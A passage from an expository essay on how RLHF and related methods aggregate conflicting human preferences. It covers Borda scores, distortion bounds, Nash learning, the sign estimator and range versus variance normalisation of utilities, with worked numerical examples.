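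Borda(x) = Σ μ(y)·σ(r(x) − r(y))

Here σ(t) = 1/(1 + exp(−t)) is the logistic function from the Bradley–Terry model. The right-hand side is the same increasing function of the score for every option, so an option with a higher Borda score also has a higher fitted score.

Ernst Zermelo published this equation in a 1929 paper on tournament results, and Bradley and Terry later rediscovered it. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell restated the result for RLHF in 2023. They studied *hidden context*, meaning anything that influences an annotator's answer but is missing from the data, such as who the annotator is or which standard they had in mind. A pooled dataset leaves out this kind of information. The result also applies to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), a popular method that trains the language model on the comparisons without first fitting a separate reward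 model.

How Borda scores relate to utilities depends on the noise. Suppose every annotator follows the Bradley–Terry model with the same β. If β is small, the logistic function is close to a straight line, σ(t) ≈ 1/2 + t/4. Averaging over annotators gives

Borda(x) ≈ 1/2 + (β/4)·(average utility of x − average utility of the opponents)

Every option faces the same opponents, so noisy answers produce a ranking by average utility. If β is large, each person picks the option they prefer almost every time, even when the preference is slight. The Borda score then depends only on how people rank the options.

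In the example with Ana and Ben, β is 0.1 and there are equal numbers of comparisons for each pair of options. The table shows how often each option wins against the other two.

| Comparisons in the pool | A wins | B wins | C wins | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half from Ana, half from Ben | 49.4% | 51.2% | 49.4% | B |
| The same, but Ben answers as if his utilities were three times as large | 39.6% | 50.1% | 60.3% | C |
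| Two thirds from Ana, one third from Ben | 54.7% | 52.3% | 43.0% | A |

In the first row, the pooled fit agrees with the sum of the original numbers. In the second row, Ben may care more or just answer more consistently, so consistency acts as a weight, as it did when engineers fitted a separate model to each person. In the third row, the number of questions each person happens to answer also acts as a weight.

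Ben's influence is limited because he can't prefer C more than 100% of the time. If he became perfectly consistent while Ana stayed the same, C's score would rise only from 60% to 65%. If Ana became perfectly consistent too, the comparisons for every pair would split evenly and all three options would tie. They would still tie if Ana's value for B fell from 7 to 1, but with β at 0.1, the same change would cut B's score from 51% to 44%.

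### The effect of the options sampled

A response's Borda score depends on which other responses it is compared with, so developers influence the result when they choose the comparisons. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with two equally common types of user. The first type values three responses at 6, 1 and 4, and the second values them at 3, 9 and 4. The three responses average 4.5, 5 and 4, so the second has the highest average value.

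When the third response makes up 2% of the sampled responses, and the other two share the rest equally, the pooled fit also ranks the second response highest. At 4%, it ranks the first response highest. The first response beats the third in about 57% of comparisons and the second beats it in only 52%, so extra comparisons with the third response help the first more than the second. Collecting more data doesn't remove the effect. The ranking also depends on the noise level. With equal sampling, the first response ranks above the second, but halving β reverses their order.

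A response's share of a language model's sample can be largely accidental, because the model may word the same answer in many slightly different ways, and each paraphrase counts as another response to compare against. Halpern and colleagues describe a correction by Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, who weight each response by how much of the space of possible responses lies closest to it. Near-duplicates then share the weight that one response would have had. This method requires choosing how to measure the distance between two responses.

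Borda scores also favour options that few people strongly dislike over options that some people love. Another example from Shirali and colleagues has three types of user. Those who like long summaries value short, medium and long ones at 0, 1 and 4, those who like short summaries value them at 4, 1 and 0, and those who slightly prefer medium summaries value them at 0, 1 and 0. Long and short summaries each average 1.33, and medium ones average 1. Yet medium summaries win about 50.3% of their comparisons with each of the others, so they get the highest fitted score.

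Shirali and colleagues looked for the same pattern in Pew Research Center surveys. One question asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase, with four answers ranging from "very likely" to "not at all likely". The researchers estimated each answer's utility for Republicans (45% of respondents), Democrats (48%) and everyone else (7%). The third answer had the highest Borda score, although each group ranked it second or third. "Not at all likely" had the highest average utility and was the Republicans' first choice. Moving a fifth of the sampling probability between answers was enough to change the Borda winner.

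They found similar discrepancies in other Pew surveys. However, they selected the question and inferred the utilities from the share of people giving each answer. The case therefore shows that a reversal can happen with realistic numbers, but it provides little evidence of how often reversals happen.

All this assumes that each response can be given any score, independently of the others. A real reward model is a single function that must also score responses outside its training data, so changing one score changes others. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and others showing that, when a reward model adds up weighted features of a response, every annotator can prefer response A to response B and the fitted model can still score B higher. The pooled fit can therefore violate even the weak Pareto condition, which the Borda count satisfies.

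### How much average utility can be lost

The examples show that the pooled fit can miss the option with the highest average utility, but they don't show how much average utility this can lose. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure this with *distortion*, the worst-case ratio between the best achievable average utility and the average utility a method delivers. A method with a distortion of 1 always finds the best option, while one with a distortion of 3 can deliver as little as a third of the best achievable average utility.

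Their model has these assumptions:

- Every user's utilities lie between 0 and 1.
- Every user answers according to the Bradley–Terry model, and β is the same for everyone.
- Developers draw the two options in each comparison independently from the same distribution, and nothing in the data identifies the user's type.
- The number of users is unlimited, so bad luck in sampling plays no part.

Gölz and colleagues prove that if each user makes just one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

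K(β) = (β/2)·(1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β))

when there are many options. K is close to 1 for small β and close to β/2 for large β. They suggest a realistic value by supposing that a user picks their least favourite option over their favourite 1% of the time. That makes β about 4.6 and K about 2.34.

The bound arises because the logistic function flattens away from zero. Near zero, a preference shifts the chance of a favourable answer by β/4 per unit of utility. A preference of the maximum strength, 1, shifts it by only σ(β) − 1/2. K is the ratio of the first number to the second, so weak preferences count up to K times as much per unit of utility as strong ones.

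To prove the bound, Gölz and colleagues construct a population in which this does the most damage. When β is 5, about 2.5% of users value one special option at 1 and all the others at 0. The rest value it at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. The special option's average utility is about 0.025 and every other option's is just under 0.01, so the special option is about 2.5 times as good.

In the data, the few enthusiasts exactly offset the many users who are slightly against the special option, so it wins half of its comparisons. Everyone is indifferent among the other options, so those pairs split evenly too. The data would look the same if a different option were the special one, so any method can only guess which one it is. One comparison per user therefore can't identify average utility, however many users take part. Halpern and colleagues add that the problem arises even with two options,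 unless the probability of an answer is a linear function of the utility difference.

With two or more comparisons per user, a method could detect that the people who choose the special option over one alternative also choose it over others. But the bound K still holds for any method, such as Borda, that gives an option a probability of at most 1/m if it loses to every alternative by majority vote, where m is the number of options.

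When nothing limits how far training can move the model, the distortion of the pooled fit is at most K², or about 5.5 at the realistic noise level. With three or more options it is strictly worse than K, and for large β it is at least about β, while the upper bound K² grows like β²/4. Random mistakes make these figures much better than the traditional ones for voting, because people make more mistakes when they care less. If voters report their rankings without noise, Borda's distortion is infinite, and even the best randomised rules get worse as the number of options grows.

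Distortion is meaningful only if utilities can be compared between people. Its value depends on the zero of the utility scale as well as the unit. In the original example, the average utilities of B and A are 5.5 and 5, a ratio of 1.1. Adding 100 to both people's utilities changes none of their choices but reduces the ratio to about 1.005.

The assumption of a common β matters even more. Suppose Ana gets utility 1 from X and 0 from Y, while Ben gets 0 from X and 0.01 from Y. Ana prefers X in 90% of her comparisons, and Ben is so careful that he prefers Y in 99% of his. Y then wins 54.5% of the pooled comparisons, although the average utility of X is 100 times higher. That ratio would grow without limit if Ben's stake shrank and he still preferred Y 99% of the time. The theorem doesn't cover this case because it assumes everyone has the same noise level. But the comparisons would look the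 same if Ben shared Ana's β and cared more than she does, so the data can't show whether the theorem applies.

### Nash learning from human feedback

*Nash learning from human feedback*, proposed by Rémi Munos and others, achieves the lowest distortion that Gölz and colleagues' lower bound allows. It uses the win rates between pairs of responses directly, without fitting a single score to each response, and treats training as a game between two policies. Each policy produces a response, and a policy wins if people are more likely to prefer its response. The goal of training is an equilibrium, which is a policy that no opponent can beat more than half the time.

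For a single prompt and a fixed set of responses, the equilibrium is a voting rule called *maximal lotteries*. If one response beats every other by majority, the rule picks it with certainty. Sometimes there is no such response, as when *a* beats *b* in 60% of comparisons, *b* beats *c* in 70%, and *c* beats *a* in 60%. This can happen even when every annotator has a consistent ranking. Any list of scores would have to put one of the three on top, even though a majority prefers another response to it. The maximal lottery picks *a* with 50% probability and *b* and *c* with 25% each. Against this mixture, each of the three responses wins half the time.

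The distortion of this rule is K at most, and the proof takes only a few lines. The equilibrium policy wins at least half of its comparisons against any opponent, including the policy with the highest average utility. For utilities between 0 and 1, the bend in the logistic curve gives

(win rate − 1/2) ≤ (β/4)·U − (σ(β) − 1/2)·U*

where U is the average utility of the equilibrium policy and U* is the highest achievable average. The left-hand side is at least 0, so U*/U can't be more than (β/4)/(σ(β) − 1/2), which is K.

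The maximal lottery also avoids some of the sampling problems. In the first example from Shirali and colleagues, the second response beats each of the others by a small majority, so the lottery picks it no matter how often the third response appears in the data. Exact duplicates make no difference either, though Halpern and colleagues warn that near-duplicates can still change the lottery.

Nash learning does not solve the scale problem, however. With the original numbers, it picks B for Ana and Ben because B narrowly beats both A and C. If Ben answers as though his utilities were tripled, C beats A in 61% of comparisons and beats B in 59%, so Nash learning picks C. The pooled reward model also switches from B to C.

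### When training limits how far the model can move

The drift penalty in RLHF depends on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, a measure of how far apart the trained and starting models are in the probabilities they give to the same responses. Gölz and colleagues treat the penalty as a fixed limit on this divergence, which they show is equivalent. They compare each method with the best policy within the limit. Nash learning still has a distortion of at most K if the opponent in the game is under the same limit. The distortion of RLHF can grow exponentially with β.

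The construction has three responses, a, b and c, and the figures here are for β = 10. One user in 2,500 values b at 1 and the other two responses at 0. Everyone else values c at 1, a at 0.1 and b at 0. The average utility is almost 1 for c, about 0.1 for a and 0.0004 for b. Developers draw c about 22,000 times as often as a or b, so nearly every comparison includes c.

Both a and b lose to c almost every time, but the small group of enthusiasts raises b's win rate against c to about 4.5 in every 10,000 comparisons, compared with about 3.2 for a. In direct comparisons a would beat b 73% of the time, but these are so rare that they have little effect on the fit, so the reward model scores b above a.

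This would not matter if there were no limit on how far training could move the model, because c has the highest score and the highest average utility. But suppose that the KL limit is log 2, and that the starting model produces a and b about half the time each and almost never produces c. The limit is then just large enough for training to make either a or b nearly certain, but too small for it to make c common. RLHF puts nearly all the probability on b. Putting it on a would also have been within the limit, and would have given about 250 times the average utility.

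The result is even worse if developers can choose pairs in a correlated way rather than drawing each response independently, because RLHF's distortion then has no upper limit for any value of β. Gölz and colleagues think this could affect Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to users' comparisons, because it deliberately shows new and highly ranked models more often.

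### A more favourable result for RLHF

Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, including Nika Haghtalab from the earlier team, argue in *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026) that the exponential loss is caused by a mismatch between the responses people compare and the responses the starting model produces, not by disagreement among users. In the example above, c dominates the comparisons, but the starting model hardly ever produces it.

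They measure the mismatch by a number B, an upper bound on the logarithm of the ratio between a response's probability in the comparison data and its probability under the starting model. In what they call a representative range of KL penalties, the distortion is of order β·B, up to logarithmic factors. When the two distributions are the same, the distortion is of order β, like Nash learning's guarantee, so RLHF is then as good as possible up to a constant factor. Gölz and colleagues had left this case open, with only a lower bound of about β.

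The two results are compatible because their assumptions differ in two ways. Gölz and colleagues allow any mismatch, while Oko and colleagues' bound weakens as the mismatch grows. Oko and colleagues also analyse RLHF with *reward clipping*, which limits how extreme the fitted scores can be. Clipping could matter in the three-response example, where the harm comes from a small difference between two very low scores, because raising both to the same minimum would remove that difference.

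Developers can partly control the mismatch. It should be small if annotators compare fresh responses from the model in training, and larger if developers reuse an old dataset or responses from another model. The lay summary of *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* describes the loss as relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme, which seems a fair reading of the bound. But a distortion of order β can be a substantial loss, and the result still assumes that people answer according to the Bradley–Terry model.

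### The sign estimator

*The Sign Estimator* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2025) tries to recover the order of average utilities exactly by making an assumption about how people differ. It begins with a case where the pooled fit goes wrong. Suppose 70% of users value an option at 1 and the other 30% value it at −10, compared with an alternative that everyone values at 0. With β at 1, the option wins 51.2% of comparisons, so it gets a positive score even though its average utility is −2.3. If the minority's value fell to −1,000, the fitted score would hardly change, because the minority already rejects the option nearly every time.

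They also work out how the pooled fit weights people when each user's utility is a weighted sum of a response's features, with the feature weights given by a vector θ. If the feature differences between compared responses are normally distributed, the fitted vector points in the direction of the average of w·θ across users, where w is the average variance of a user's answers. This variance is highest for users who choose almost at random, so the fit gives uncertain users more weight than confident ones.

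People with very strong preferences still influence the fit, but their influence stops growing as their preferences get stronger. Under Aouad and colleagues' assumptions, w shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the length of θ once θ is long, so w·θ approaches a fixed length instead of zero. Their conclusion that, in the limit, the fit ignores the people who care most therefore seems too strong. Ben's influence reaches the same ceiling when he becomes perfectly consistent.

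The usual training loss measures how well a model predicts how often people prefer one response to another. The sign estimator replaces it with a loss based only on how often the model's ordering of two responses agrees with the recorded answer. With unlimited data, the best model orders each pair as the majority does, if such an ordering exists.

Majorities are informative about averages under one condition, that people's deviations from the average utility are symmetric. This means that for every group whose utilities differ from the average in one direction, an equally large group differs by the same amount in the other. When two responses have equal average utility, these groups' answers cancel out and the vote splits evenly. Raising one response's average tips the vote towards it, so the majority always prefers the response with the higher average.

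Two principals who supply equal numbers of comparisons always meet this condition, because their deviations from the average are opposites. At any shared β, most of Ana and Ben's pooled answers favour one option over another exactly when its total utility is higher. The condition also holds in a standard economic model in which tastes follow a bell curve. It fails when a minority has strong preferences and the majority has weak ones. In the 70–30 example, the sign estimator picks the wrong option too, because 51.2% of answers favour it.

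Aouad and colleagues tested the sign estimator on *digital twins*, simulated users whose answers they calibrated to real people, and did not force the population to be symmetric. The angle between the estimated vector and the true average vector was 63 degrees with the usual fit and 41 degrees with the sign estimator. The usual fit disagreed with the population's average preference on 12% of pairs, and the sign estimator on 8%. They report that the sign estimator also compares favourably with methods that keep track of each individual's answers.

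An error of 41 degrees is still large. It would produce disagreement on about 23% of pairs if feature differences were equally likely in every direction, so much of the error presumably lies in features that matter little for the pairs tested. The improvement is encouraging, but scoring the test required each twin's utility on a common scale, which the simulation supplied and real annotators' answers don't.

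### Collecting more from each annotator

Several proposals keep more information about who gave which answer. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell suggested *distributional preference learning*, which Gölz and colleagues describe as estimating a distribution of scores for each response instead of a single score. Developers can take a wide distribution as a warning that hidden context is affecting the answers. But such a method is limited in what it can detect from isolated answers. If the vote on two responses splits evenly, everyone may be indifferent, or two equally large groups may have strong and opposite preferences.

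Linking answers from the same person helps separate these cases. Halpern and colleagues cite work showing that, under fairly mild conditions, two comparisons per annotator are enough to identify the types of user and how common each is. Developers could then maximise average utility or pursue another goal, such as protecting the worst-off group. Response times also give some information about how strongly a person prefers an option.

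Shirali and colleagues show that developers can partly correct DPO's objective towards average utility if each comparison is linked to another one by the same annotator. If every type of user has judged every pair, there is a training loss that finds the best policy given enough data. But this loss uses only the pairs on which all types agree, and Shirali and colleagues prove that no loss that trains the policy directly, as DPO does, can use the other pairs and still guarantee finding the best policy. For a population with many disagreements, that would waste most of the data. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each type, which takes more computation and storage.

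Fitting a separate reward model to each user would nearly solve the problem in Gölz and colleagues' setting. With many answers from one user and a known β, the Bradley–Terry fit recovers that user's utilities up to an added constant, and it is then easy to choose the option with the highest average. Shirali and colleagues prove that, with this kind of data, averages and other weighted sums are essentially the only rules worth considering. Their test is that a rule must rank the responses the same way for every set of utilities consistent with the answers. Averages pass because adding a constant to any user's utilities doesn't change the order of the averages, while rules based on the worst-off person or on the product of utilities fail.

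That argument assumes β is known. If β is unknown and may differ between people, Ben's answers are also consistent with utilities three times as large, which would give C the highest average instead of B. The average then fails Shirali and colleagues' test as well.

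## Rescaling each utility by its range or its variance

If the data can't show how many of Ben's points equal one of Ana's, a designer can impose an exchange rate, usually by rescaling every principal's utility so that all have the same spread. The two most discussed measures of spread are the range (the gap in utility between a principal's best and worst options) and the variance.

*Range normalisation* gives the worst option 0 and the best option 1:

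r(x) = (u(x) − u(worst)) / (u(best) − u(worst))

*Variance normalisation* also needs a probability distribution over the options, which sets how much each one counts. If m is the mean of u under that distribution and s is its standard deviation (the square root of the variance), then

z(x) = (u(x) − m) / s

The rescaled utility has mean 0 and variance 1.

Both formulas remove the arbitrary zero and unit. If we replace u by a·u + b, with a positive, the constant b cancels in each numerator. The numerator and the denominator are then both multiplied by a, so a cancels too. The only exception is a principal who is indifferent between all the options, because the denominator is then zero. Such a principal can't affect the choice, so their utility can stay as it is.

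Range normalisation also cancels the noise parameter β. Answering carefully tripled Ben's fitted scores, but they become 0, 0.4 and 1 with or without the tripling, so he no longer gains influence by being attentive.

With A, B and C as the options, B wins under range normalisation, as in the earlier example. Under variance normalisation, if the three options are equally probable, Ana's values become 1.03, 0.32 and −1.35, and Ben's become −1.14, −0.16 and 1.30. The totals are −0.10, 0.16 and −0.05, so B wins again.

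### Relative utilitarianism

Economists call the sum of range-normalised utilities *relative utilitarianism*. The normalisation is older than the name: according to *Fair Utilitarianism*, Arrow credited it to Abraham Kaplan in 1951. In *Relative Utilitarianism*, Dhillon and Mertens (1999) proved that this is the only rule that meets a weakened set of Arrow's conditions, applied to preferences over lotteries. Their main change was to independence of irrelevant alternatives, from which they removed the requirement that the group's preferences ignore how intense people's preferences are.

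Börgers and Choo (2017), in *Revealed Relative Utilitarianism*, gave a simpler derivation. They imagine a planner who satisfies Harsanyi's premises, and they ask what exchange rate the planner's choices reveal. Suppose a small amount of probability moves from Ben's worst option to his best. How much would have to move from Ana's best option to her worst for the planner to be indifferent? Three conditions force the answer to be "the same amount", whatever people's preferences are:

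- *Separability.* The rate between two people depends only on those two people's preferences.
- *Invariance.* Some options are redundant, because everyone regards each of them as equivalent to a lottery over the other options. If people change their minds only about which lotteries these are, the rate stays the same.
- *Anonymity.* The planner treats everyone symmetrically.

Separability prevents the planner from protecting minorities by giving extra weight to people with unusual tastes, and invariance prevents the planner from discounting someone for having bad taste. The proof requires at least three people and more than six times as many options as people, so it doesn't cover Ana, Ben and their three options. Börgers and Choo offer the conditions as a description of how a planner might behave, and don't argue that a planner should follow them.

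Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, make an ethical argument that works even with only two people. They measure the strength of a preference by probabilities. Ana is indifferent between B and a 70% chance of A (with C otherwise), so her preference for A over B has a strength of 0.3. Ben's preference for B over A has a strength of 0.4. Karni and Weymark then add one condition to Harsanyi's premises. If two people disagree about two lotteries with equal strength, and everyone else is indifferent, the group must be indifferent between the lotteries.

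Ana prefers A to C and Ben prefers C to A, each with a strength of 1, so the group must rank A and C equal. By Harsanyi's theorem, the group maximises a weighted sum of the normalised utilities, and A and C tie only if the two weights are equal. With equal weights, B comes first. This result depends mostly on the decision to treat these strengths as comparable between people.

### The equal-influence argument for variance

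The same scale problem arises for one person who is unsure which moral theory is correct, because each theory may measure how much better one act is than another in its own units. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020), in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, treat the two problems together, though they mostly discuss theories. They judge each normalisation by a principle of "equal say", which holds that theories with equal credence should have equal influence on decisions. The counterpart for people is that principals with equal weights should have equal influence.

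They argue that range normalisation fails this test. Their example is Sophie, who has 99% credence in a form of utilitarianism and 1% in an absolutist theory that forbids lying. The utilitarian scale runs from ten billion lives of agony to ten billion happy lives. A murderer comes to Sophie's door, and she can save her family by lying. Range normalisation makes the lie as bad on the absolutist theory as forcing ten billion people into lives of agony is on the utilitarian one. Under range normalisation, Sophie should therefore not lie, even if her credence in the absolutist theory were only 0.000001%.

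This happens because the absolutist theory sorts nearly all acts into two groups, so even an everyday decision can involve its full range. The same thing can happen with people. Suppose there are 100 options. Ben values 50 of them at 1 and the rest at 0. Ana values one at 1, one at −1 and the rest at 0. Range normalisation makes Ana's step from an ordinary option to her favourite count half as much as Ben's step from a bad option to a good one. Variance normalisation makes it count about 3.5 times as much, which gives Ana more say over the few options she cares about because she is indifferent among the rest.

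Cotton-Barratt and colleagues also give two formal arguments for variance. The first treats a utility function as a point in space, with one coordinate for each option. A function that gives every option the same number has no influence on the choice, so they measure a principal's influence by the distance from the principal's function to the nearest constant one. For Ana's 10, 7 and 0, the nearest constant function gives every option 5.67 and is about 7.26 away. Ben's distance is about 7.12. The distance is always the standard deviation multiplied by the square root of the number of options, so equalizing the distances also equalizes the variances.

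This argument relies on straight-line distance. If distance instead means the largest difference in any single coordinate, the same argument supports range normalisation. If it means the sum of the differences, the argument supports equalising the average deviation from the median option. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues accept that straight-line distance isn't obviously the right choice.

The second argument comes from the theory of voting power. Suppose nobody knows yet what the other principals want, and Ana receives a little extra weight. That weight changes the decision only when the group is almost tied between two options. The chance that it does so is proportional to the difference between Ana's utilities for the two options, because a larger difference can overturn a larger lead. Her gain from changing the decision is also proportional to this difference, so her expected gain is proportional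 to its square. The squared difference, averaged over pairs of options, is twice the variance of her utilities, so principals with equal variance expect the same gain from the same extra weight.

If influence means only the chance of tipping the decision, the average absolute difference between options replaces the variance. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues prefer to count the gain as well, since a principal cares more about winning when more is at stake. They recommend variance mainly because it is the only measure that both of their arguments can support.

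I think the voting argument is the better of the two, but it supports a weaker claim than "equal say" suggests. It assumes that, before anyone's preferences are known, all the options are equally likely to be popular. Once the preferences are known, if Ana is in a group with 99 people like Ben, she will have almost no influence on any decision, even though her utility has the same variance as theirs.

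Abram Demski's forum post *Comparing Utilities* introduced the debate to many AI alignment researchers. Demski points out that range normalisation rewards people for exaggerating, since a principal can report 1 for every acceptable option and 0 for the rest. Extreme reports like these increase the variance, so variance normalisation shrinks them. But this protection requires everyone to agree on how probable the outcomes are. After a strong warning from Jameson Quinn, a specialist in voting theory, Demski concluded that range normalisation was probably better in practice. (Demski describes the variance method as dividing a utility by its variance, but only dividing by the standard deviation makes the arbitrary unit cancel.)

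### Adding a fourth option

Now suppose the assistant can also choose D, which is worth −20 to Ana and 3 to Ben. Both of them rank D below B, so it ought to make no difference. The range-normalised values become:

| Option | Ana | Ben | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| B | 0.9 | 0.4 | 1.3 |
| C | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |
| D | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |

C now wins. It also wins under variance normalisation, where the totals are −0.25 for A, 0.59 for B, 1.65 for C and −1.99 for D if the four options are equally probable.

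Adding D widens Ana's range from 10 to 30 and leaves Ben's at 10. Each of her original points now counts for a third as much, which has the same effect as tripling Ben's utility. Ana has lost influence over the choice between B and C because she would hate D. A commenter on Stuart Armstrong's forum post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* makes this complaint about range normalisation, arguing that it gives overwhelming weight to any theory that rates no outcome as very bad.

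That post describes joint work by Armstrong, Cotton-Barratt, Ord and MacAskill. It compares five measures of spread, and Armstrong reports that none was clearly better in every way. He favours the gap between a principal's best option and their average option. He reasons that an agent's job is to move the outcome from random to best, and that the worst possible outcome shouldn't matter. Letting it matter may also invite extortion. The follow-up, *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, also interprets this gap as the most utility that an agent that didn't know its own utility function would give up to learn it.

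Sen had earlier mentioned a scale that amounts to equalising the gap between the average option and the worst. He mentioned it to argue that several scales look equally fair, so it is hard to justify any one of them. The table compares these measures by how much each multiplies Ben's original utility relative to Ana's. As before, B wins only if the multiplier is between 0.75 and about 1.17.

| Measure that is made equal | Multiplier with A, B and C | Choice | Multiplier after adding D | Choice |
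|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best minus worst (range) | 1.00 | B | 3.00 | C |
| Standard deviation | 1.02 | B | 3.22 | C |
| Average gap between two options | 1.00 | B | 3.13 | C |
| Best minus average | 0.81 | B | 1.87 | C |
| Average minus worst | 1.21 | C | 4.53 | C |
| Best minus average of the principals' favourites | 1.00 | B | 1.00 | B |

Sen's alternative picks C even without D, so his objection has practical consequences. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues reply that both measures that use the average and one extreme are biased. If a principal has a few terrible options, turning their utility upside down gives them a few wonderful options instead. The two versions should have equal influence, as they do under range and variance, but these measures give one more influence than the other.

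The last row comes from another suggestion in the comments on Armstrong's post. It averages only over the options that the principals would choose for themselves. Armstrong adopted this baseline in *Best utility normalisation method to date?* (2019). Ana's favourite is A and Ben's is C, so the average is 5 for each of them, and D has no effect because it is nobody's favourite. However, a new favourite can still change the ranking of the other options. For example, an option worth 30 to Ana and 0 to Ben would raise Ben's multiplier to 3 and put C above B.

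### Fixing the option set in advance

The example with D violates two conditions, both called independence of irrelevant alternatives. It violates the one in Sen's theorem because the group's ranking of B against C now depends on Ana's utility for D. The other condition concerns choices from different menus. If the group picks B from A, B and C, then once D is added it can pick D but must not switch to C.

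Defenders of normalisation accept the first violation. The abstract of Dhillon and Mertens's paper opens with a quotation defending this on the grounds that, if comparisons between people have to be based on their preferences, the evidence that one person's preference is stronger must come from how both rank other alternatives. Börgers and Choo's invariance condition keeps a weaker kind of independence, which ignores only redundant options. An option worth 5 to both Ana and Ben would be redundant, because both would consider it equivalent to a coin toss between A and C. Adding it would leave both ranges unchanged. D isn't redundant, because no lottery over A, B and C is as bad for Ana as D.

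The second violation is harder to defend. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that any method that renormalises utilities for each menu can produce cyclic choices. When a menu has only two options, all such methods give each principal's preferred option the same advantage, so the option whose supporters have more total weight wins. For example, three equally weighted principals might rank the options C > B > A, A > C > B and B > A > C. Two of the three prefer B to A, two prefer C to B, and two prefer A to C, so an assistant offered these pairs one at a time would choose in a cycle.

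Their remedy is to normalise once, over all the menus that might arise. Each menu gets a probability, fixed in advance, and the method equalises the expected range or variance of each person's utility. Suppose 1% of the assistant's menus include D and the rest contain only A, B and C. Ana's expected range is then 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 30 = 10.2, and Ben's is 10. Ben's multiplier is therefore 1.02 for every menu, and the assistant picks B whether or not D is available. This remains true as long as D appears in fewer than one menu in twelve.

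Fixing the scale makes the assistant's choices consistent, but the first violation remains. If Ana's value for D rose to 0, her range would be 10 on every menu. When D is common, this would switch the group's choice from C to B, even though nobody's view of B or C had changed. Whoever chooses the fixed probabilities can also favour Ana or Ben, because those probabilities determine the exchange rate.

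The right probabilities are also hard to know. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues admit that people will often have little idea where an option falls in the distribution of all possible options. They reply that they are describing what makes a decision correct, and that how to make one in practice is a separate question. This reply is reasonable in moral philosophy, but an engineer also needs a practical procedure.

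Armstrong's results suggest that the difficulty is greater for variance than for range. If every principal values two options equally, deleting one never changes anyone's range, but it can change the variance. With D available and all options equally probable, adding paraphrases of A, B and C until there were 40 versions of each would lower D's probability enough that variance normalisation would pick B again. As with Borda scores, the designer would have to decide which paraphrases count as separate options.

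Armstrong usually takes the options to be policies and rescales the expected return of each policy, which has the advantage that potential-based shaping makes no difference. But a policy may depend on details that no principal cares about, such as the colour of ink in a proposal. Armstrong shows that such details can change a utility's variance relative to another's, while its range stays the same. He considers this a serious problem because it means designers can't ignore irrelevant details. But one commenter points out that listing all policies is often impractical, and that variance is easier to estimate from a sample. A sample will usually miss a rare worst case, which the range depends on.

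### Mild and intense preferences

One objection is that equal scales treat mild and intense preferences alike. Suppose an AI assistant is booking a restaurant for Ana, who has a slight preference about the food, and Ben, who has a serious allergy. If the assistant rescales each utility by its range over the available restaurants, the gap between best and worst is 1 for both people, so Ana's slight preference can outweigh Ben's allergy.

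Normalising over a wider set of decisions solves much of this problem. Suppose that across everything the assistant might do, the gap between best and worst is 1,000 points for both Ana and Ben, each on their own scale. If the choice of restaurant accounts for 10 of Ana's points and 500 of Ben's, the normalised stakes are 0.01 for Ana and 0.5 for Ben. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues consider this a more important reason to fix the scale in advance than avoiding the cycles. It allows a decision, such as whether to lie, to have higher stakes under one theory than under another.

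The wider scale still can't represent a person who cares less than others about everything. Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their method treats people as having equal capacities for well-being "even if they do not". They defend this as an ethical principle, following the economist Lionel Robbins. They suggest that an objective measure of well-being might be a worse basis for group decisions, because it would give more weight to people with a greater capacity for well-being.

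*Justifications of Welfare Guarantees under Normalized Utilities* (Aziz, 2019) also gives fairness as one reason for normalising. Without normalisation, whoever has the largest numbers has the most influence on the sum, and people can gain by reporting enormous ones. The paper adds a guarantee that doesn't depend on comparing utilities between people. If a system achieves at least 90% of the highest possible normalised total, no alternative can give every principal more than 1/0.9 times their current normalised utility (about 11% more), because the total would then exceed the maximum. The guarantee still holds if someone's utility is later multiplied by any positive number, but it depends on where the zeros are.

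So the objection succeeds when the scale covers only one menu, but it relies on a comparison that choices can't confirm when the scale covers a person's whole range of concerns. A designer with other evidence about intensity, such as Ben's medical records, has good reason to use it. Without such evidence, giving everyone the same scale is a defensible convention, as long as the designer doesn't mistake it for a measurement.

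Normalisation has a further problem when the utilities are learned. Suppose Ana is indifferent between A, B and C, but random variation in her answers gives fitted scores of 0.02, 0 and −0.01. Range normalisation stretches these to 1, 0.33 and 0, so sampling error is given as much weight as Ben's real preferences. The engineers could leave ranges below some minimum unstretched. But fitted scores measure each person's utility in units of the noise in that person's answers, so using the same minimum for everybody brings back the comparison between people that normalisation was supposed to avoid.

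### Standardising rewards during training

Engineers face a related problem when they train a language model on several rewards at once. Some RLHF methods generate a group of responses to each prompt and compare each response's reward with the rewards of the others. These "critic-less" methods don't train a second network to predict rewards. The best known is *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO), which subtracts the group's mean reward from each response's reward and divides the result by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

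If engineers add several rewards before this step, the one that varies most has the most influence. If they standardise each reward first and then add, every reward has the same variance within the group. The second procedure is variance normalisation with the sampled responses as the options, and it depends on the options in the same way. Suppose a formatting reward is 1 for correct formatting and 0 otherwise. In a group of eight responses, if half are badly formatted, each bad one scores −1 after standardisation. If only one is bad, it scores about −2.65 for the same mistake.

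Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra report in *RVPO* that current critic-less methods average the rewards for several objectives. These rewards stand for objectives such as safety and formatting, not people, so the developer doesn't have to be fair to them. If the model's answers become safe but badly formatted, the developer can change the weights and train the model again. If the rewards stood for Ana and Ben, the same code would set an exchange rate between their utilities, and a developer who adjusted it would be taking sides.

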